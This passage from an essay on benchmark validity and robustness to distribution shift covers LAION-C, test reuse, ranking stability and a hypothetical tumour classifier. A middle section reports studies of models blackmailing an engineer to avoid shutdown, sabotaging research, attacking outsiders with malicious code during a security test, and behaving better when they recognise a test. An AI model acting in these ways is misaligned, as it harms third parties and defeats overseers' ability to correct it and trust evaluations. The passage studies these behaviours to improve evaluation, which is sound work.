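To check that these were less familiar than the old corruptions, they compared the features of LAION images with those of each benchmark, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It treats each collection as a bell-shaped cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The FID from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. But FID compares whole collections, while Mintun and colleagues' distance compares the closest matches. If LAION contained 100,000 mosaics, they would make up 0.025% of it and would hardly change the FID.

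Li and colleagues also point out that models find LAION-C much harder. Difficulty is weak evidence of novelty, because a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys information. They had also set the distortion strengths so that, at the highest level, either people or a standard network could do no better than guess.

LAION-C compared models with 19 volunteers, who saw each distorted image for 2.5 seconds and assigned it to one of 16 categories. The best models matched or beat the best volunteers, so at least some models could use the information left in the images. LAION-C also separated the models better than older benchmarks did. Among nine models pre-trained on the same two-billion-image collection, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other common OOD test sets.

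This novelty makes LAION-C less realistic. A hospital's scanner may blur a slide, but it will never cut one into bent vertical lines. Few users will encounter such distortions, so LAION-C results are relevant to their conditions only if models that handle strange distortions also tend to handle ordinary ones that the benchmark doesn't include. The images could also lose their novelty, since later web collections may include LAION-C itself or pictures made with its published methods.

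### Scoring and simulating unfamiliarity

*Domain Generalization In-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how unfamiliar the existing benchmarks are. It compares the domains of standard domain-generalisation benchmarks in pairs, using a network that scores how unusual an image is relative to a reference set. The domains within each benchmark clustered together. Holding out one of them may therefore be only a small shift for CLIP, even if it was a large one for the networks of 2017. Son and colleagues suggest that pre-training data may already have contained these domains. The clustering does not prove this, because a network that had learned to ignore style would also place a sketched dog close to a photographed one.

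They then ranked 33 datasets by their distance from ImageNet, combining a score for the images with a score for the class names. After further training on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on the more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.76 between distance and performance. The correlation was only −0.10 for the image score alone and −0.61 for the class-name score. The scale therefore predicted performance mainly by how unfamiliar the categories were, and a suite of datasets spread evenly along it may vary less in visual conditions than their distances suggest. The scale also measures distance from ImageNet, not from CLIP's original training data, so CLIP may still have seen a distant dataset.

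To avoid the compute needed for retraining, they tried to make CLIP forget by training it until its features for images from DomainNet were indistinguishable from its features for random noise. DomainNet includes photographs, paintings and several kinds of drawing. At the same time, they trained CLIP on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general ability.

| Test images | Original CLIP | Preserving training only | With forgetting |
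|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| Quick doodles | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| Average of the 33 datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

The forgetting also reduced accuracy on datasets it did not target. On doodles, the model did no better than guessing among DomainNet's 345 classes. A model that has learned to treat drawings as noise may be worse at them than one that has never seen a drawing, so these figures probably understate how well CLIP would do on a style it had never seen.

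### Several versions of the same question

Language models learn from web text, which includes many published test questions and their answers. One defence is to write new questions and ask each in several versions, so that a memorised answer to one version does not help with the others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, does this with questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related versions, and most of the prompts are not public.

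The top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and they got at least one version right in every family. But they got every version right in an average of 85.8 per cent of families, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. The weakest model in the main comparison got every version right in only 18.6 per cent of families.

The lower figure need not mean that rewording confuses the best models. A model that answers each question correctly with probability 0.97, regardless of the version, gets four in a row with probability

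$$0.97^4\approx0.885.$$

Occasional random errors could therefore account for most of the drop. This matters a lot for robustness, since random errors would occur even if the question stayed the same, though it makes little difference to someone automating a task, because the task fails either way. To distinguish random errors from failures caused by the change, an evaluator could check whether a model that fails one version fails it every time.

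Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This breakdown is more useful to a developer than the overall score because it identifies a type of input on which the models are unreliable.

Kelly and colleagues' design suits their aim of measuring reliability. The four versions of a question differ only slightly, so a family tests whether an ability holds up under small changes. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the domain of the claim is a small region around each original question. Adding a fifth version of the mug question would make the estimate for that region more precise but would not extend the benchmark to a new kind of task. Similarly, if the tumour company photographed one slide four times under slightly different lamps, it would learn whether the diagnosis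 is stable, but nothing about performance at a hospital with a different guideline.

A newly worded question can also be of a familiar kind. The web contains many exercises in counting objects, so a model can pass by learning from similar ones without having seen these. The benchmark is also harder than a random sample of easy questions, because each original question was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore don't show typical failure rates.

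### Training on cases like the test

CLIP's training data included similar images because nobody had kept them out. Developers can also deliberately add test-like cases to correct a failure that the test revealed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) show how this can affect a test of conduct. They worked on a problem in Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down when a fictional scenario let them act on their own, for example by sending emails. They measured the problem with three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. These gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, respectively.

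They first wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, on responses that resisted the temptation. They also tried a different kind of conversation, where a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on the three honeypots. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
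|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last two models look equally good on the honeypots, but they differed on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misconduct. Training on test-like scenarios had not reduced misconduct in the audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues saw something similar in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like scenarios.

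The advice data differed from the test, but their effect also depended on the final step in producing them, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, barely lower than with no extra training. Other material that looked nothing like the test also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about that statement, together with stories of AI systems behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

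The two models that scored 1 per cent provide different evidence about coverage. The honeypots were a real shift for the model trained on advice, so passing them was evidence about other unfamiliar situations. The other model had trained on scenarios built to the same plan as the honeypots, so its score was closer to an ordinary held-out test result. Kutasov and colleagues could distinguish the models because they knew the training data and had a second test. An outside evaluator with only the honeypot scores would have rated the two models equally.

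The separate audit is also a finite test. The paper acknowledges that there may be scenarios where Claude would do harm that neither the honeypots nor the audit would detect.

### The test itself as a changed condition

Suppose that hospitals clean their slides before lending them to the company for testing. Every test set is then free of ink, however many hospitals take part. Because the testing procedure holds the presence of ink constant, more testing of the same kind will not reveal ink's effect.

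Language models can notice such differences between tests and ordinary use, for example an implausible company name, a conveniently placed temptation or a web server that behaves oddly. If a model acts differently because of these signs, being tested is itself a distribution shift, and it halves the suite's coverage, as the missing ink did.

Models can also make the opposite mistake, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In its reasoning, the model described its targets as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that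 the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full technical report, includes a follow-up with 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise gave a model a permitted target and the opportunity to attack somebody else. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Among its successors, Opus 5 did so in 1 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none.

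These models were also much more likely to mention that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 had done in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, that is, to the models more reliably acting as intended.

A simple calculation shows how much recognition would be needed to explain the improvement by itself. Let $r$ be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, $a$ its rate of misconduct in those runs and $b$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

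$$ra+(1-r)b.$$

Suppose that Opus 5 never misbehaves when it recognises a test ($a=0$) and otherwise misbehaves as often as Mythos 5 did ($b=60$ per cent). To bring the measured rate down to 1 per cent, it would have to recognise the test in more than 98 per cent of runs ($r>0.98$). If it recognised the test less often, it must also have behaved better than Mythos 5 in the runs where it didn't recognise it. But $r$ is hard to measure, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the rate of misconduct may differ between exercises for other reasons.

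Thinking that the world is simulated can bias a result in the other direction. A model may attack because it believes its targets aren't real, in which case the test overstates how often it would attack in real use. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, attacked in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of failure. After the July incident, dismissing them would be unwise, because a model can hold the same belief when its targets are real.

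A model's beliefs about a test's purpose seem to matter more than whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations during ordinary use. The models had to respond appropriately to cues such as warnings and restrictions. All six did worse in the tests, so these tests made the models look less safe than they were. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

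A small experiment by a LessWrong user fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which models often cheat and added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of "agent behaviour". Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The line gives a clue to the test's purpose as well as its existence, so this result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single task.

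Test recognition is likely to affect more results as models improve. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had almost never recognised tests a few months earlier but now did so nearly as often as American ones. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that an analysis of the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic did not report how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour or in which direction, which readers would need to know to correct the audit's results.

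Evaluators can include test recognition in the suite by running each scenario several times with different hints about whether it is a test and what it measures. If the results barely change, recognition matters less. This covers only the hints they think of, and a scenario with none of them may still look artificial in a way they haven't noticed. Comparing test results with ordinary use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids having to list the hints, but it requires records of how people use the model, which an outside evaluator would have to get from the developer.

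## Objections to counting benchmark gains as progress on robustness

Researchers usually report progress on robustness as a higher score on a suite of shifted tests. Suppose version 1 of the tumour classifier averaged 84 per cent on the company's six test sets and version 2 averages 91 per cent. The company announces that its classifier has become more robust. A critic could object that the score doesn't measure robustness, that past shifts are no guide to new ones, or that the developers tuned version 2 to the tests. People who give the best-known defence of benchmarks accept much of this, but argue that the rankings can be trusted even when the scores cannot.

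### What a score has to do with robustness

The objection from validity has four steps:

1. A benchmark score describes how a model performs on particular data under a particular metric.
2. A claim of robustness is about how the model performs on other data.
3. Nothing follows about other data without further assumptions.
4. So a higher score does not, by itself, show greater robustness.

This argument is sound, but a score can still be evidence of robustness if somebody states the missing assumptions and supports them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, work out what those assumptions are. They write $M(F)$ for the measured scores of a set of models, $A$ for the assumptions and $I$ for the wider inference:

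$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I.$$

They take this approach from validity theory, which psychologists developed for testing people. An intelligence test records answers to puzzles, and an employer who hires people by their scores needs a separate argument that the puzzles predict good work. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the argument for benchmarks into steps, four of which apply to the tumour classifier:

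| Step | What the company infers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The classifier would score about the same on further slides from the same source | The test slides are independent of the classifier, independently drawn from one distribution, and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would score about the same on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and distributions, and the metric is informative about other metrics |
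| Conceptualisation | It is good at finding tumours | The benchmark captures the essentials of that task, its data represent the classes, and its metric reflects success |
| Decision | A hospital should use it | The rule for deciding reflects benefits and harms, treats groups of patients fairly, and has no damaging side effects |

These conditions are presented as sufficient, so weaker ones may be enough in some cases. But each step of the inference relies on the steps before it, so a failure at one can undermine the whole inference.

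Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet. In its annual competition, a model could make five guesses for each photograph, and the reported error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015. Many people took this as progress on image classification in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka find the generalisation step well supported, even though researchers reused the same test photographs for years.

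Absolute benchmark scores do not carry over to new data, as Recht and colleagues found with ImageNetV2, but the ranking of models is more stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a comparison in which 16 ImageNet models ranked in almost the same order on other image collections.

Conceptualisation is only partly supported. The organisers of the ImageNet competition added 90 breeds of dog to make it harder, and about a fifth of the photographs have more than one plausible label. The five-guess metric can also favour worse guesses. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan count as correct, while standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier count as an error, though all five would be sensible for a dog sitting in a street. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that models ranked higher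 on ImageNet also tend to rank higher on other image-classification benchmarks.

Extrapolation is harder when the claim is itself about robustness, because extrapolation depends mainly on performance staying stable across related distributions. That stability is a background assumption for someone who claims that a model classifies images well, but it is almost the conclusion that the tumour company wants to reach. The six test sets can't establish stability for conditions outside the suite, so the company needs other support, such as a random sample of hospitals or a reason to think that the classifier ignores the stain.

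### External validity and "general" benchmarks

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues) reviewed 107 survey papers from many branches of machine learning and found surprisingly consistent complaints about evaluation. A later paper, *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022), focuses on one of these complaints. It defines a learning problem as a dataset paired with a metric, and external validity as how far methods and findings carry over from one learning problem to another.

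Critics cite reading-comprehension tests on which models answered surprisingly well without seeing the question, sometimes better than models that had seen it. They also point out that BLEU, a widely used automatic score for translations, has ranked systems differently from human judges, so researchers who raise a system's BLEU score may be making its translations worse.

Liao and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of progress. In *algorithm transfer*, a method keeps its advantage over other methods on a new learning problem. Residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, have this property, but a method that exploits a spurious correlation does not. In *learning problem transfer*, a series of improvements on one benchmark reappears when researchers adapt the same models to another. A field can therefore make real progress on a benchmark even if some individual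 gains do not transfer. The company's seven-point gain is a single improvement, so counting it as progress on robustness requires evidence of algorithm transfer.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to presenting any benchmark as a measure of general ability. Their title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that no benchmark can measure general ability, because it covers an open-ended range of uses and every benchmark is finite, specific and tied to a context.

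The more convincing objection to counting benchmark gains as progress on robustness concerns how researchers choose a benchmark's contents. According to Raji and colleagues, they mostly assemble what is easily available, without a theory of the ability or a systematic way of selecting tasks. ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions fit this description. The fact that a benchmark is finite is not enough to support the objection. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is also finite, but it is informative about millions because the pollsters drew the sample from a defined population.

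Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful. In the 1980s, the American defence research agency DARPA promoted shared tests for narrow jobs such as speech recognition, where people could compare the test with the practical task. A robustness suite can have a similarly narrow purpose. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), another framework based on validity theory, asks whether an evaluation covers all the relevant cases. No suite could cover every possible shift, but the company's six test sets cover the scanners and stain strengths that the company might list in a contract.

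### The problem of induction

A classifier's passing results at ten hospitals are evidence that it will pass at an eleventh only if the eleventh resembles the ten in the ways that affect its performance. Those results cannot establish the resemblance, so on their own they give no reason to expect the classifier to pass at the eleventh.

David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century. Logic alone doesn't guarantee that the future will resemble the past, and we can't argue that it will because it always has, since that assumes what we want to prove. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman added that past observations fit many different regularities. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions for emeralds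 first examined after it.

The company faces a practical version of Goodman's problem. If all ten hospitals circle tumours in ink, the results fit both "the classifier works at hospitals" and "the classifier works at hospitals that use ink". A test on slides without ink would distinguish between them, but the ten hospitals will always share other properties that nobody has varied.

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, describe deployment as two inductions. The machine generalises from training examples to new ones, and people predict that the next environment will be sufficiently like the tested ones. The machine's generalisation holds in the next environment only if that prediction is right. Ordinary learning theory supports the prediction by assuming a single fixed distribution, and invariant risk minimisation by assuming that something stays fixed across a mixture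 of distributions. Both assumptions concern unobserved cases, so using them to justify the prediction is circular.

Their solution is to stop asking for reliability and ask for optimality instead, following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Suppose there are $m$ candidate methods, and that after each round we learn how well each one did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Schurz's strategy predicts a weighted average of the candidates' predictions. After $n$ rounds, the weight of candidate $P_i$ is

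$$w_n(P_i)=e^{\eta\,\mathrm{abs}_n(P_i)},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{n+1}},$$

where $\mathrm{abs}_n(P_i)$ is its total success so far. If three classifiers have been right on 90, 80 and 60 of 99 slides, the best gets about 95 per cent of the weight and the second gets nearly all the rest. For suitable measures of loss, the strategy's success rate falls short of the best candidate's by at most

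$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

With three candidates, this is 19 percentage points after 100 rounds and 6 points after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of cases, even one an opponent has chosen, so it doesn't depend on the future resembling the past.

This is an impressive way round Hume's problem, but it doesn't give the company what it wants. The strategy needs the correct answer after every round, so in practice pathologists have to keep checking the slides. It is also guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best candidate. If all three classifiers depend on ink, the strategy will fail along with them at a hospital that uses none.

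Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe research on robustness as trial and error that combines expert knowledge, outside test data and repeated retraining. They also discuss the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's proposal that a process needs to be reliable only in circumstances similar to the actual ones, as long as the range of circumstances is large enough to rule out luck. On this view, a hospital can rely on the classifier even if it doesn't work on every conceivable slide.

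The inductive objection applies equally to tomorrow's slides from a hospital that supplied training data, and to predictions about any medicine or bridge, so it seems to give no special reason to distrust benchmark gains. It does show that the evidence for a prediction always includes a judgement that the new cases are similar in relevant ways. A pathologist can explain why another laboratory with the same scanner, stain and guideline is similar and why a liver clinic is not. Those reasons can be mistaken, as they would be if nobody had thought of ink, but if a company states them, others can look for the mistake.

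### When the test becomes part of development

The objection from reuse is about how researchers behave:

1. Once a suite is public, developers choose between methods by their scores on it.
2. Choosing the highest score makes that score too optimistic as a forecast for new data.
3. So rising scores on a public suite do not show rising performance on new shifts.

Developers certainly behave this way. How much harm it does depends on how often they use the test and on what they are trying to forecast. Grote and colleagues give the strict rule, which is to use a test set only once, after choosing the model. If a developer instead measures $k$ models that were all finished before anyone saw the test data, Hoeffding's inequality still limits the gap between measured and true accuracy. With 95 per cent probability, every gap is at most

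$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

| What counts as one draw | Number of draws ($n$) | One model | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in the ImageNet test set | 50,000 | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |
| Slides | 2,000 | 3.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Corruptions, if someone had drawn them at random | 15 | 35 points | 59 points |

Trying 1,000 models therefore makes a forecast about further photographs of the same kind only slightly less reliable. But a forecast about further *shifts* is based on a sample of only 15 shifts, however many photographs each corrupted set contains, and the bound is too wide to be useful even for one model.

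The gaps can be larger if developers use earlier results to design the next model. Someone who knows nothing about tumours could submit 501 sets of coin-toss answers for the 2,000 slides, half of which show tumours, then reverse every set that scored below 50 per cent and take a majority vote for each slide. The vote would score about 65 per cent on the test but do no better than guessing on new slides.

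This trick works even if the company reveals only whether each set scored above or below half, so hiding the exact scores is not enough. Limiting how many times a developer can use the test does help. If a developer submits ten models in turn and learns only whether each one passed, the possible sequences of verdicts can lead to at most 1,023 different models. The bound for 2,000 slides is still about five points, provided that the test influenced the developer only through those verdicts.

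Real developers overfit to a test set far less than someone who submits coin-toss answers. Researchers found no sign of overfitting when they built new test sets for ImageNet (ImageNetV2) and for SQuAD, a collection of reading questions. One likely reason is that models resemble each other, so trying another model reveals less about the test set than trying an unrelated set of answers would.

Gains may also come from models learning the quirks of a benchmark's labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' accuracy on the original labels with their accuracy on newly collected ones. The two rose closely together among the less accurate half of the models, but the relationship was weaker among the more accurate half. Several models' predictions matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. Among the more accurate models, a further gain on the original labels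 was therefore weak evidence of better image classification.

More importantly, these reassuring results concern new examples of a familiar kind, while the objection is about new shifts, where the evidence is worse. Gains on ImageNet-C shrank on Mintun and colleagues' dissimilar corruptions, and Claude's gains from training on honeypot-like scenarios did not extend to a separate audit. In both cases, developers had trained on something close to the shift in the original test. A published shift can therefore become a development set even if nobody overfits to its individual examples.

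These objections support testing on distant shifts that the developers have never seen, and using them once. The drawbacks are that someone independent has to hold the data, each use makes the next one less informative, and results from different years may come from different tests. In the meantime, developers can keep using the public suite to compare designs, as long as they report its scores as development results.

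### Benchmarks that keep changing

Another response to reuse is to keep adding examples that fool the latest model, as ANLI did. *Dynabench* (2021) quotes ANLI's aim of providing a moving target instead of a static benchmark that models would eventually saturate.

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) prove that when data collection and model training simply alternate, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. A more complicated, hierarchical design guarantees strictly more progress. They support the analysis with simulations on two popular datasets.

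More rounds can fail to help because the error on ordinary slides may rise. Suppose the company trains each new classifier on a mixture with equal shares of ordinary slides and of difficult slides from each round so far, and always reaches 5 per cent error on the mixture. After one round, ordinary slides make up half of the mixture, so the error on them could be as high as 10 per cent. After four rounds they make up a fifth, and it could be 25 per cent. The company could prevent this by giving ordinary slides a fixed, larger share, but it would then have less room to correct errors on the difficult ones.

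The theorem shows that progress can stall, not that it always will, so it doesn't count against every dynamic benchmark. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare. A classifier that scores 60 per cent on the third round's slides may be better than one that scores 70 per cent on the first round's. To measure progress, the company would have to run both classifiers on the same slides, preferably ones chosen without regard to whether either classifier fails on them.

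### The case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the criticisms but still defends benchmarks. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that researchers mainly need to know which of two methods is better, and that models rank in the same order on different datasets even when their scores change. If so, a method that ranks higher than earlier ones is real progress.

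In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They wanted to find out whether researchers would have preferred the same network designs if they had spent the 2010s competing on a different dataset.

| | ImageNet | ImageNot |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,000, many of them closely related | 1,000 arbitrary nouns, none from ImageNet |
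| Source of images | Image searches | A web collection of five billion captioned images |
| Labels | People checked them | Software matched captions to dictionary definitions |
| Accuracy of AlexNet (2012) | 57% | About 40% |
| Accuracy of EfficientNet V2 (2021) | 85% | About 60% |
| Ratio of the two accuracies | 1.49 | About 1.5 |

A network trained to tell ImageNot from ImageNet was right 97 per cent of the time. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine important designs on ImageNot from scratch, after fixing rules for tuning so that they couldn't nudge the results towards the known order. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and their improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

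Salaudeen and Hardt found that nine models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, even though ImageNot has much noisier labels and the models scored lower on it. That order would occur by chance once in 362,880 attempts, so this is strong evidence that the designs were not merely suited to ImageNet. It also supports the claim that score levels and rankings are different things. Related theory from the same group, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, implies that a benchmark builder with unreliable annotators does best to collect just one label per example.

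But ImageNot did not test robustness to distribution shift. Each network was trained on ImageNot's training images before being evaluated on its test images, so every test was in-distribution. The result would help the tumour company decide which design to train if the fourth hospital supplied thousands of labelled slides. It does not show whether a classifier already trained on slides from three hospitals will work at the fourth, or which of several such classifiers will do best there.

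In Salaudeen and Hardt's experiment, EfficientNet V2 came first on ordinary images and ConvNeXt second. ConvNeXt moved ahead when they averaged accuracy over 17 treatments of the test images, most of them random alterations such as blurring and cropping. The order changed on both datasets, so the two benchmarks still agreed, but someone who had seen only the ordinary results would have picked the wrong model for altered images.

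Rankings are less stable in other settings too. *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose among models that connect images with text, found that ranking them by ImageNet accuracy misses how their order changes between datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a competition in which 160 teams predicted outcomes for teenagers, such as school grades. When researchers resampled the evaluation data, the top model for grades changed more than half the time because the leading models' scores were so close.

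Hardt makes similar concessions about language models. Developers train them on unknown parts of the web, so a worse model may rank higher because its training included more preparation for the test. Benchmarks that combine many tasks also no longer have the stable rankings of the ImageNet years, for the reasons Zhang and Hardt found. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable.

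Hardt's remedy for unequal preparation is to train every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it would defeat the purpose of a robustness test. If all the classifiers were trained on slides from the fourth hospital, the test would no longer show how well they perform on a hospital absent from their training data.

### Does a stable ranking make a model safe to use?

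Suppose a hospital will accept a classifier only if it misses at most 5 per cent of tumours, and that pathologists working alone miss 10 per cent everywhere:

| Share of tumours missed | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 8% | 20% | 30% |
| Version 2 | 4% | 12% | 25% |
| Pathologists alone | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Version 2 beats version 1 at all three hospitals, so their ranking is stable. The developers are right to continue with version 2, but it meets the hospital's standard at only one of the three.

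The hospital should compare version 2 with its own pathologists, and a defender of rankings could reply that this is also a ranking, since every decision is a comparison. But this ranking changes from one hospital to the next, because the shift affects the classifier and not the pathologists. To predict the ranking at its own site, a hospital needs to know how many tumours the classifier would miss there, and absolute figures of this kind transfer badly.

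In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo explains the dispute between critics and defenders by distinguishing two uses of a benchmark. A developer uses it as a compass, to find a direction for improvement. A buyer or regulator may want a certificate, which requires the level of the score to be meaningful. A developer who misreads the benchmark typically wastes some training time, but when an unready system is certified, the people it harms usually had no part in the test. Koyejo adds that a benchmark should not be trusted automatically even as a compass, because training aimed at it can distort the ranking.

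This problem is hardest for regulators, who increasingly use benchmarks to assess possible harms, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). A company can try a system privately before committing to it, but a regulator often needs public evidence in advance, and developers will optimise for whatever pass mark the regulator sets. Certificates exist in some narrow areas, including medical devices, and would probably cover a tumour classifier. Koyejo argues that nobody yet knows how to build a general certificate for open-ended systems.

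Hardt's defence succeeds for researchers choosing between methods, at least where the methods differ clearly and the datasets resemble those on which rankings have proved stable. It does not extend to deciding whether to use a model, because that decision also involves Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions about harms, fairness and side effects, which no ranking by average accuracy addresses.

### Rewriting an overbroad claim

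These objections still allow narrower claims. The company could say only that version 2 scored 91 per cent on six test sets, which would be true but of little use to a new customer. A useful claim has to go beyond the tested cases, and the company can defend it by stating how far beyond them it extends and why.

The company's first draft reads: "Version 2 is robust to distribution shift, with accuracy on our benchmark up from 84 to 91 per cent." Suppose the company used the six test sets throughout development, then tested the finished classifier once on 2,000 slides from each of ten hospitals. It chose the hospitals at random from the 400 on a register that use the two supported scanners and the current diagnostic guideline. Measured accuracy was at least 90 per cent at all ten.

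A claim of robustness needs a quantity and a limit. Because of Hornischer's theorem, the company can't promise a fixed safety margin around every condition in which the classifier passes, but it can promise a minimum accuracy. After asking pathologists what they would accept, it chooses 90 per cent.

A claim about "distribution shift" needs a list of what varied and what did not, as in Farquhar and Gal's template, and it also needs a defined population. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, asks researchers to name the population their claim is about, say where they sampled the data, and justify treating the sample as representative. The company can do all three for its hospitals, because it drew them at random from a register, but its six test sets were not sampled from any such population.

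The developers used the tests behind the two "our benchmark" scores to choose between designs, so the scores are better evidence for comparing versions than for a forecast. The company should report them separately and say how it used them. The results from the ten hospitals do support the forecast. With no failures among ten random draws, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of failing hospitals is 26 per cent.

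The revised claim could read:

> We drew ten hospitals at random in March 2026 from the 400 on the register that use scanner A or B and the current guideline. None had supplied training data. After finishing version 2, we tested it once at each hospital on 2,000 lymph-node slides from adults. It was right on at least 90 per cent of the slides at all ten. We are 95 per cent confident that it would have passed the same test at 74 per cent or more of the 400 hospitals. In development, it also scored higher on average than version 1 on six test sets that varied the scanner and the stain. We have not tested other organs, scanners or guidelines, and the estimate does not cover practices that hospitals adopt after March 2026.

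This is much less impressive than the first draft, and some customers will notice that as many as a quarter of hospitals could be below the limit. A hospital could then ask its pathologists to check 300 of its own slides, chosen at random, before relying on the classifier, which would measure accuracy there to within about eight percentage points. If the company wants to claim 95 per cent of hospitals instead of 74, it has to test at 59 hospitals without a failure, and adding more stain strengths to its six test sets would not help.
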